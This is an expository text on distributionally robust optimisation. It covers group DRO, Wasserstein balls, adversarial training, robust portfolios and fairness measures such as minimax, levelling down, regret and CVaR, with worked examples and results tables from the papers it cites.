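The exponential update accumulates differences in loss. If one group's loss stays 0.9 above another's and the step size is 0.01, the first group has 99% of the weight after 500 updates. This is the right outcome in the running example, because group B is worse off under both models. It is harmful if the group has too few examples for the model to learn much from. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group's loss can also stay high because the group is simply hard to predict. In both cases, training neglects everybody else with little benefit to the group that receives the weight.

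Johnny and colleagues faced this risk because their training data included only five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. They added a penalty, with strength $\alpha$, on the KL divergence between the group weights and equal weights. These are the F1 scores:

| $\alpha$ | Average over both sexes | Women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 0.804 | 0.526 |
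| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.316 |

The best score came with $\alpha=0.5$, but this is weak evidence that the penalty helps. In the published formulas, the penalty depends only on the group weights, so it doesn't affect the model's gradient. The rule that updates the weights also leaves it out. If the code follows the formulas, $\alpha$ has no effect and the differences in score are due to chance. The irregular pattern of the scores is consistent with this.

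Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use a penalty that does restrain the adversary:

$$\max_q\ \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gL_g(\theta)-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{g=1}^m\Big(q_g-\frac1m\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

With two groups whose losses are 0.1 and 1.0, the weight on the worse-off group is $0.5+0.45/\kappa$, capped at 1. At $\kappa=3$ it is 0.65, and for any $\kappa$ of 0.9 or less all the weight goes to that group, as in plain group DRO. As $\kappa$ grows, the weights approach equality.

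Developers usually choose $\kappa$ by training one model for each candidate value and comparing the worst-group losses on validation data. Shen and colleagues instead adjust $\kappa$ while training a single model. They fit the network's final layer to the training data under the penalised objective, while adjusting $\kappa$ and the earlier layers to reduce the worst-group loss on the validation data. This method depends even more on having enough validation examples from the smallest group.

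## Wasserstein balls: moving the data points

A Wasserstein ball includes new inputs because its adversary can move the training examples. Group DRO can give the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set any weight, but it can't add other pictures of waterbirds on land. The ball protects a model against small changes in its inputs, but it does little for a minority group on which the model performs poorly unless the developer also builds the groups into the ball.

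### The cost of turning one dataset into another

Suppose that one dataset contains two patients, aged 40 and 60, and another contains two patients, aged 41 and 63. Each patient has half of the weight in their dataset, and the distance between two patients is their age difference in years. Moving 40 to 41 and 60 to 63 gives an average distance of $(1+3)/2=2$. The opposite pairing gives $(23+19)/2=21$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all ways of moving the first dataset onto the second, which is 2 here.

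In general, a plan may split an example's weight between several destinations. If $c(z,x)$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $z$, the distance is

$$d_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c(Z,X)\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all joint distributions in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Z$ has distribution $Q$. The order-1 distance uses ordinary distance as the cost. The order-2 distance uses squared distance and takes the square root of the result.

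We can use Kantorovich duality, which Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey, to confirm that no other plan moves the patients a shorter average distance. For order 1, the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between the two datasets' averages of any function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. Age is such a function, and its averages are 50 and 52, so every plan moves the patients an average distance of at least 2.

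The ball of radius 2 around the first dataset therefore includes the second. Every divergence ball excludes it, because no reweighting of patients aged 40 and 60 produces one aged 41. A Wasserstein ball also allows reweighting, but how much weight can move depends on how far apart the examples are. Moving a tenth of the total weight from age 40 to age 60 gives a distance of $0.1\times20=2$, which is the full radius.

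### A price for moving each example

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but its worst case has a dual form with one extra variable. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, state it for continuous losses and costs:

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\,\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda\,c(z,x_i)\big\}\Big\}.$$

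Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For each example, the inner supremum is the largest value of loss minus penalty that the adversary can reach by moving $x_i$. It is never below the example's ordinary loss, because leaving $x_i$ in place incurs no penalty. The term $\lambda r$ is the penalty for using all the transport the ball allows. If $\lambda$ is low, the adversary gains from moving examples far, so the suprema are large. If $\lambda$ is high, the examples stay where they are, but $\lambda r$ is large.

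Every price gives an upper bound. For any $Q$ in the ball, take a plan $\pi$ that costs at most $r$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta;Z)-\lambda c(Z,X)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z,X)],$$

where the first term is at most the average of the suprema and the second is at most $\lambda r$. The theorem adds that the lowest of these bounds is exact.

### Why the worst case becomes a penalty on the coefficients

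For some models the dual has a simple solution. Take linear regression with one input, absolute loss $|y-\beta x|$ and the order-1 distance, and let the adversary move only the inputs. Moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most $|\beta|$. Suppose $\beta=2$. If the dual's penalty per unit of distance is below 2, the loss minus the total penalty grows without limit as an example moves further, so the supremum is infinite. If the penalty is 2 or more per unit, no move increases this difference, and each supremum is the ordinary loss. The best penalty is therefore 2 per unit, and the worst case is the average loss plus $2r$. A radius of $r=0.1$ adds 0.2, which the adversary can achieve by moving every input by 0.1 in the direction that increases its error.

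With several inputs, the worst case is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\beta^\top x_i|+r\,\|\beta\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance between inputs. Suppose the coefficients are 3 and $-4$. With Euclidean distance, the norm of the coefficients is 5. If distance is the largest change in any single input, it is the sum of their absolute values, 7. If distance is the sum of the changes, it is the largest absolute value, 4. Statisticians have long used such penalties to prevent overfitting. DRO gives them a concrete meaning, in which the strength of the penalty is how far the data may move on average and its form depends on how we measure distance.

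*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), by Soroosh Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, covers a wider class of losses. For the logistic loss with fixed labels, the worst case is again the average loss plus $r\|\beta\|_*$. The loss rises at nearly its maximum rate only where the model is confidently wrong. The adversary therefore approaches this value, without reaching it, by moving a tiny share of the weight a very long way.

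*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), by Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy, treats squared loss with the order-2 distance. If $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the average squared error on the data, the worst case is

$$\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\,\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

If distance is measured by the largest change in any single input, minimising this expression is the square-root lasso, an established method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The adversary moves each data point's inputs in proportion to that point's current error, which multiplies every error by the same factor. For example, if the root mean squared error is 0.5, the coefficient norm is 2 and the radius is 0.1, each error grows by 40% and the root mean squared error rises to 0.7.

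### Choosing the radius

In 2015 Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn proposed a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This radius shrinks slowly when there are many inputs, because a sample then approaches the true distribution slowly. With $n$ data points and $d > 2$ inputs, the radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it with ten inputs takes about 1,000 times as much data.

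The worst-case loss over the ball can exceed the true loss even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. Rui Gao used this in 2020 to show that, under suitable conditions, a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is large enough for the worst-case loss to bound the true loss, so four times as much data halves the radius. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy reach the same rate by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true coefficients are optimal.

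Like the shrinking divergence balls, balls with these radii correct for sampling error and are not designed to protect a minority.

### Adversarial training

For a neural network, even finding the highest loss reachable from one example can be very hard. Sinha and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with ReLUs, a common activation function with a kink at zero. They therefore fix the price $\lambda$ instead of the radius, and use smooth activation functions. Each training step has three parts:

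1. Draw a training example $x$.
2. Starting from $x$, take 15 gradient steps in $z$ to increase $\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,x)$.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss at the point reached.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to raise its loss. A high penalty weight makes the search in part 2 easy. Suppose the loss is $z^2$, the example is at 1, and the penalty is the weight times the squared distance moved. With a weight of 3, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak at 1.5. With a weight of 1 or less, it rises without limit. In general, the weight must exceed a bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes, so the guarantees apply only to small perturbations.

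The method also gives a certificate that, for any radius $r$, the worst-case loss on the true population is at most $\lambda r$ plus the average supremum on the training data, plus an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this error may be too large for the certificate to be useful for deep networks in security-critical work.

On the MNIST digits, ERM, the new method and three other kinds of adversarial training all reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. On images with small perturbations, all four adversarial methods made fewer errors than ERM, and the new method was the most robust. Against large perturbations, it did worse than the others. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

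They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the physics. The figures are the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart went too far, up to a limit of 400:

| Test environment | Usual training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

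The gains are large, and robust training did not reduce performance in the original environment. However, the experiments changed only the physics of a single simple task, and none of them measured performance on subgroups.

### What a plain Wasserstein ball does for subgroups

In linear regression with absolute loss, the worst case adds $r\|\beta\|_*$ regardless of whose examples have the high losses, so the penalty does not upweight a minority. Suppose the two models in the running example are linear, with coefficient norms of 1 and 2, and the radius is 0.1. Their worst cases are then $0.28+0.1=0.38$ and $0.36+0.2=0.56$, so DRO picks model 1, as ERM does. If we swap the norms, the worst cases are 0.48 and 0.46, and DRO picks model 2 because its coefficients are now smaller, not because its loss on group B is lower. The square-root lasso does not upweight a minority either, since it multiplies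 everyone's squared error by the same factor.

The ball can still bound a group's loss if it contains the group's distribution, but that may require a very large radius. For a group with share $p$, the order-1 distance from the whole population is $1-p$ times the distance between the group and everyone else. If group B makes up 20% of the population and is at distance 3 from group A, the radius must be at least 2.4. With a coefficient norm of 2, the bound on group B's loss is then the average loss plus 4.8, which is too loose to be useful. If labels cannot move, no radius is large enough for a group whose mix of labels differs from the population's.

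Letting the adversary flip labels at a fixed transport cost does not help either. Flipping a label raises the logistic loss most where the model is confidently right, so the adversary targets the people the model serves best.

With more flexible models, the effect depends on where the examples lie. In one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, 70% of the points belonged to an inner class and the rest formed a ring around it. Their method pushed the boundary outwards, giving the majority class extra margin, because the adversary had more inner points than outer ones to move across it.

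### Fairness penalties and balls around each group

Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, combine a Wasserstein ball with a fairness penalty for logistic regression. The penalty is $\eta$ times the difference between two groups' average losses on people whose true label is positive, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. The adversary must keep the share of each combination of group and label the same as in the data. If it cannot change anybody's group or label, the worst case is the larger of the two values of

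$$\text{average loss}+\eta\,(L_a-L_b)+r\,\|\beta\|_*\Big(1+\frac{\eta}{p_a}\Big),$$

taking the groups $a$ and $b$ in either order. Here $L_a$ is the average loss on group $a$'s positive examples, and $p_a$ is their share of the data. The fairness term gives extra weight to positive examples from the worse-off group, and the penalty on the coefficients is stronger if those examples are rare. The problem is convex as long as $\eta$ is no larger than the smaller of the two shares.

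Taskesen and colleagues trained ordinary, fair and robust fair classifiers on 150 examples from each of four datasets. The robust version also let the adversary change groups and labels at a cost. The gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, fair | Accuracy, robust fair | Gap, ordinary | Gap, fair | Gap, robust fair |
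|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 78% | 78% | 78% | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Adult | 80% | 80% | 79% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| COMPAS | 65% | 65% | 58% | 25 | 24 | 11 |
| Arrhythmia | 63% | 62% | 61% | 17 | 12 | 7 |

Adding the ball narrowed the gap on three datasets, though on COMPAS it lowered accuracy by seven points. An earlier fairness method without a Wasserstein ball did about as well on COMPAS and Arrhythmia, with gaps of 12 and 8 points at the same accuracy. The gaps also varied by several points between runs.

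A regulator can use the same ball to audit a finished classifier. The adversary moves people with positive labels across the decision boundary to make the gap in true positive rates between groups as wide as possible. Moving a person who is farther from the boundary uses more of the ball's radius. Each move changes a group's true positive rate more if the group has few positive examples, by 10 percentage points in a group with 10 but by only 1 point in a group with 100. The audit shows how much a small change in the test data could alter the measured unfairness.

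Another design puts a separate Wasserstein ball of radius $r_g$ around each group $g$ and then applies group DRO to the groups' worst-case losses. For linear regression with absolute loss, group $g$'s worst-case loss is $L_g+r_g\|\beta\|_*$. Equal radii add the same amount to every group's loss, so they do not change which group is worst off. With $r_g = C/\sqrt{n_g}$, the added term resembles Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size, except that it also grows with the size of the coefficients.

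Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, tested this design with a small neural network on the Adult income data. They defined six groups by race and income, and made education levels equally common in training but not in testing. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs:

| | ERM | Plain Wasserstein DRO | Group DRO | Ball around each group |
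|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over groups | 54.7 | 51.7 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Worst group | 8.2 | 2.9 | 56.1 | 61.3 |

Plain Wasserstein DRO was worse than ERM for the worst group. Only about a quarter of the people had high incomes, so a model that nearly always predicts a low income will be wrong for nearly everyone in the high-income groups. Most of the improvement came from the group labels. Adding the balls to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by five points, but the new method's results varied by about six points. The evidence is stronger in a further test across a range of education mixes, where worst-group accuracy was 60% to 63% with the balls and about 40% to 45% with group DRO. But for each mix, Konti and colleagues reported the result for the best penalty for moving data points that they tried, and group DRO has no equivalent setting to tune.

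*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) recovers group DRO from a transport distance called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between points within each dataset and ignores where the points are. Suppose the reference dataset has two equally weighted points at a distance of 1, and four people form two groups of two. The distance between two people is 1 if they share a group and 2 if they don't. A ball of radius zero contains only exact copies of the reference, and the only pairs of people at a distance of 1 are the two groups, so the worst case is the higher group loss.

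If every two people are a distance of 1 apart, all six pairs qualify and the worst case is CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius zero would contain only the reference distribution. The construction requires groups of equal size. It describes both methods in the same way, but it still needs group labels because the developer has to put them into the distances.

### Robust portfolios

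For a fixed radius $r$, the worst-case average loss over a Wasserstein ball is a coherent risk measure, but it is not law-invariant, so Kusuoka's theorem does not apply. Suppose two shares had the same return in every recorded month. A portfolio held entirely in one share then has the same recorded losses as a portfolio split equally between the two. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two shares' losses, the worst-case average exceeds the recorded average by $r$ for the first portfolio but only $r/2$ for the second.

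Investors can also ask for the highest CVaR over the ball. Wozabal (2011), in *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures*, gives the answer for a portfolio with weights $w_j$ and this order-1 distance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+\frac{r}{\alpha}\,\max_j|w_j|,$$

where the first term is the CVaR on the recorded data. The adversary spends its whole budget on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which it can move by $r/\alpha$ on average, and it raises the loss on the asset with the largest weight. With $r=0.01$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the added term is 0.14 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.10 for equal weights.

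The formula requires a condition from *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011). For order 1, the likelihood ratios that attain the risk measure must each be either zero or the same constant. CVaR meets this condition, with ratios of 0 and $1/\alpha$, but entropic value-at-risk does not, because its ratios vary with the loss. The formula also requires that the asset losses can take any value.

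Since the weights sum to 1, the largest weight is smallest when all are equal. As the radius grows, the penalty eventually outweighs the data, and the best portfolio divides the money equally. Pflug and colleagues prove that for CVaR this happens at a finite radius. In an example with seven indices and 151 weeks of returns, equal weights became optimal at a radius of 0.026, well below their theoretical bound of 0.073. They suggest this may explain why many investors divide their money equally, and why more sophisticated strategies often fail to beat that rule. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel, 2023) proves a similar result for investors who maximise expected utility, whose best strategies approach one with the smallest possible norm.

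Wozabal tested the robust portfolios on American returns up to 2010, using only earlier data to choose each period's weights. The table gives the 5% CVaR of the losses that followed, in per cent. Losses are monthly, except for the 100 shares, where they are weekly.

| Assets | Ordinary CVaR | Robust CVaR | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 portfolios by company size and value | 8.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
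| 10 industries | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 25 portfolios by company size and value | 11.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| 48 industries | 11.9 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 100 shares | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The robust portfolios had lower tail losses in every case except the smallest, where the recorded data were apparently reliable enough that the penalty did more harm than good. They also needed less trading. Wozabal found the theoretical confidence bounds too loose to set the radius, and instead used 1% of the Wasserstein distance between two parts of the sample. That percentage came from numerical tests, so the results may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

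Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's distribution accurately, even when unsure how the assets move together. A plain Wasserstein ball does not use this knowledge, so the adversary can change both the individual distributions and the dependence between assets.

By the same argument, the robust CVaR for linear regression with absolute loss is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+r\|\beta\|_*/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ and a radius of $r=0.1$, a coefficient norm of $\|\beta\|_*=1$ adds 0.5. If both models in the running example have this norm, their robust CVaRs are 1.5 and 1.1, which differ only in the CVaR term, and DRO selects model 2.

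## Whether the lowest worst-case loss is also a uniform loss

Many of the robust objectives described so far select model 2 in the running example, yet its loss is twice as high for group B as for group A. "Uniform performance" can mean that the worst-off group has a low loss, that all groups have the same loss, or that every group has a low regret, and these aims can select different models. A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that group.

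We now add model 3, with a loss of 0.5 on every A and 0.6 on every B, and model 4, trained only for group B. The lowest achievable losses are then 0.1 for group A, from model 1, and 0.5 for group B, from model 4.

| | Loss, A | Loss, B | Average loss | Worst group's loss | Gap | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
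| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Models 2 and 3 tie on worst-group loss, model 3 has the smallest gap between groups, and model 2 has the lowest regret. If losses cannot be negative, a worst-group loss of $c$ limits the gap between any two groups to at most $c$. A low worst-group loss therefore implies nearly uniform losses only when it is close to zero, and a value of 0.6 still allows a gap of up to 0.6.

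### When the worst-group rule equalises losses

Suppose two groups, A and B, have losses that change continuously as the model changes, and the model with the lowest worst-group loss has a higher loss on B than on A. A small change that lowered B's loss would also lower the worst-group loss, which is impossible because that loss is already at its minimum. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore either equalises the two losses or leaves the worse-off group with a loss that no small change can lower.

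Both outcomes can occur in the running example if the developer may pick a model at random for each prediction, which lets the expected losses vary continuously. With only models 1 and 2 available, it is best to always use model 2, since any use of model 1 raises B's loss, and the gap between the groups stays at 0.3. With model 4 also available, using it for three sevenths of predictions and model 2 for the rest gives both groups an expected loss of 0.557. Compared with using model 2 alone, this lowers the expected loss by 0.04 for each member of B and raises it by 0.26 for each member of A.

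With more than two groups, usually at least two tie for the highest loss, and the others can have lower losses. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) found this in *Minimax Group Fairness* when they used linear regression to predict violent crime in American communities grouped by race. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and the error for mostly white communities was slightly lower.

How far a group's loss can fall depends partly on how predictable its outcomes are. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, separate the part of the loss that no model can remove. For a yes-or-no outcome, let $h(x)$ be the predicted probability of "yes" and $p_g(x)$ the true probability for members of group $g$ with inputs $x$. With squared error, the group's loss is

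$$L_g=\mathbb{E}_g\big[p_g(X)(1-p_g(X))\big]+\mathbb{E}_g\big[(h(X)-p_g(X))^2\big].$$

The first term is noise. The second is zero if the predictions match the group's true probabilities. A flexible enough model can achieve this for every group if the inputs identify each person's group, or if the true probabilities given the inputs are the same in all groups. There is then no trade-off between groups, but their losses can still differ because some groups have more noise. If the more likely outcome has a probability of 90% for everyone in group A and 60% for everyone in group B, the lowest possible losses are 0.09 and 0.24. Only worse predictions for group A or better inputs for group B can close the gap.

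Minimising the worst group's loss may change accuracy little. Using logistic regression on the Adult income data, Martinez and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 80.5% for men and 92.3% for women when they minimised the average loss. Minimising the worst group's loss gave 81.0% and 91.9%, which left a gap of nearly 11 points.

### Levelling down

Replacing model 2 with model 3 narrows the gap from 0.3 to 0.1 by raising group A's loss, with no change to group B's. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods do it routinely.

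Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it identifies a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. The developer can first reclassify borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become unacceptable, the only way left to narrow the gap is to reclassify some white patients as low-risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among Black patients.

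This happens because a requirement of equal recall does not specify what the common recall should be. Developers typically pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalise recall is to change them in both groups, raising recall in one and lowering it in the other. Raising the worse-off group's recall to the other group's original level would mean overriding predictions that are more likely to be right.

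Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the Adult and German credit data. In each case the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Some of that fall may have been necessary to help the other group, and these runs do not show how much was avoidable. But a developer could easily overlook the fall, because fairness reports usually give only the gap.

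Diana and colleagues give a clearer comparison, in which they trained the same kind of classifier on the COMPAS data on reoffending, once to minimise the highest group error and once to equalise the errors. Group errors were between about 0.295 and 0.325 in the minimax version and 0.38 to 0.39 in the equalised version, so equalising left every group worse off. On data about bicycle hire in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising only raised the errors for autumn and winter to the level of the worst season. Both comparisons use training data, but the direction of the result follows from the definition of the minimax value as the lowest achievable worst-group loss. If a model has the same loss $e$ on every group, then $e$ is also its worst-group loss, so it cannot be below the minimax value. Under the minimax model, every group's loss is at or below that value.

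This argument assumes that people care only about their own loss. A gap can be harmful in itself if members of two groups compete for the same jobs, or if it starts the disparity amplification described earlier. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justifiable, but conclude that it rarely is in practice and that developers do not collect the evidence needed to justify it. They propose setting a minimum acceptable standard for every group instead.

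Diana and colleagues solve a similar problem, minimising the average loss while keeping every group's loss below a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.7 in the running example, the best policy uses model 2 for three quarters of predictions and model 1 for the rest. Group B's loss is then 0.7, group A's is 0.25 and the average is 0.34. On COMPAS, they applied the ceiling to false positives, people the classifier wrongly predicts will reoffend. The most accurate classifier had a false positive rate of 37% in its worst group. A ceiling of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a ceiling of zero raised it to 44%.

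### Choosing between models with the same worst loss

The worst-group loss alone gives no reason to prefer model 2 to model 3. Martinez and colleagues also require the model to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. This excludes only model 3. Among the Pareto-optimal models, they choose the one with the lowest worst-group loss, here model 2. If some Pareto-optimal model has equal losses on all groups, they choose it, so they give up equality only when it would needlessly harm some group.

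With three or more groups, Pareto-optimal models can still have the same worst-case loss. For example, one model might have losses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on three groups, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest loss, then the third-highest, and so on. This rule selects the second model, whose second-highest loss is 0.3 rather than 0.5.

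Martinez and colleagues tested their method on predicting which intensive-care patients would die, using clinical notes. They formed eight groups from age, ethnicity and whether the patient died, because ordinary training did badly on patients who died. They also took their finished model and adjusted its predictions to equalise the groups' accuracy. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | All patients | Average over groups | Worst group | Largest gap |
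|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

The equalising step is a case of levelling down, because it narrowed the gap by about six points and lowered the average over groups by six, with no gain for the worst group. The minimax model's overall accuracy is 13 points below ERM's, but the worst group's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 72.6%, so this was not levelling down.

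### Regret when some groups are noisier

A group with noisy data has a high loss under every model, so the worst-group rule may concentrate on it to little effect. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to minimise the highest regret instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X)]-\inf_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta';X)]\Big\}.$$

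Subtracting the lowest achievable loss removes the part of the loss caused by noise that no model can avoid. In one example, one source always produces 0.1 and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true means are 0.1 and 0.5. A developer must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate for both, and the loss is the squared error.

| Estimate | Loss, constant source | Loss, noisy source | Regret, constant source | Regret, noisy source |
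|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because 0.26 is below 0.29, although noise accounts for 0.25 of each loss. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, which is much better for the constant source and barely worse for the noisy one.

Minimax regret can also lead to a worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two groups. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the models' highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. Minimax regret selects the second model, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the third model's on the first group but 0.5 higher on the second group. DRO selects the third model, which most people would prefer.

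The formula is closely related to the convex risk measures described earlier, with the lowest achievable loss on $Q$ as the penalty $c(Q)$. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one scales with the loss, so changing the units of the loss does not change the choice of model. It is also one way to set the amount subtracted from each group's loss in Słowik and Bottou's version of group DRO.

Whether to subtract each group's lowest achievable loss is partly a moral question. If group B's lowest loss is 0.5 because its outcomes are inherently unpredictable, no model can do better. But it may also be 0.5 because the developer recorded less useful information about group B, and subtracting it then treats a fixable disadvantage as unavoidable. The lowest loss is also hard to estimate for a small group, because a flexible model can fit a few training examples almost perfectly and make the group's regret look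 larger than it is.

### Fairness risk measures

Developers can also combine all the group losses into one number, with more weight on the higher ones. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, imagine drawing a group at random with probability equal to its share, and treat that group's average loss as an uncertain loss. A risk measure then scores the model. They propose seven axioms for it:

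| Axiom | Reason |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Lowering every group's loss should not worsen the score |
| Translation | Adding the same amount to every loss leaves the inequality unchanged |
| Positive homogeneity | Changing the units should not change the choice of model |
| Convexity | Splitting the population more finely should not lower the risk automatically |
| Lower semicontinuity | A technical condition on limits |
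| Aversity | The score should exceed the average unless all group losses are equal |
| Law invariance | Only the losses and shares should matter, not the groups' names |

The first five conditions amount to coherence, so every fairness risk measure is a worst-case average over some set of group weights. The worst-group loss satisfies aversity here because each group counts as a single outcome. It failed a similar condition in an earlier example because losses there varied within groups. Law invariance is open to dispute, since some people think a history of discrimination gives particular groups a stronger claim. Williamson and Menon allow for this by letting the developer replace the groups' shares with other weights.

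Monotonicity rules out objectives that reward levelling down, such as the mean plus twice the upward spread discussed earlier. The mean plus the standard deviation of the group losses has the same fault. Williamson and Menon also exclude it, but they do so on the grounds that it is not convex, although it is.

Their main proposal is the CVaR of the group losses. With group shares $p_g$ and $\alpha$ as the worst fraction, the problem is

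$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\sum_g p_g\,(L_g(\theta)-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the average loss, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst-group loss. For four equally weighted groups with losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, it equals 0.45 at $\alpha=1$, 0.7 at $\alpha=1/2$ and 0.9 at $\alpha=1/4$. If every person is a separate group, it is the ordinary CVaR used earlier.

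Intermediate values of $\alpha$ are useful when no model can lower one group's loss. If that loss is 0.9 under every model and no other group's loss is higher, all models have the same worst-group loss, but the average of the two highest losses still falls when the second-highest falls. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) makes a similar case for averaging the highest few group losses, which limits the influence of a few outlier groups.

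Williamson and Menon tested the method with linear models on artificial data and on Adult, with sex as the group, over 100 random splits of each dataset. As they changed $\alpha$ to make the objective more risk-averse, the difference in true positive rates between groups fell and the overall error rose, so $\alpha$ controls the trade-off as intended. The results were broadly competitive with those of an existing method that constrains the difference directly. However, two groups are too few to test what CVaR adds to simply choosing a weight for each group.

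A low value of such a measure does not guarantee a small gap. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) point out that such a measure combines the groups into a single figure that depends heavily on their shares. Model 1, for example, has a CVaR of only 0.46 at $\alpha=0.5$, although its gap is 0.9.

In 2026 the approach was extended to problems with several classes. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, apply a coherent measure three times: to the examples of each group within a class, then across the groups in that class, and finally across the classes. The result is still coherent. To combine two groups, they use

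$$p_AL_A+p_BL_B+\kappa\,p_Ap_B\,|L_A-L_B|,\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1.$$

This penalises the gap, but never enough for raising the lower loss to improve the score. At $\kappa=1$, models 1, 2 and 3 score 0.424, 0.408 and 0.536, so model 2 is the best and model 3 is clearly the worst.

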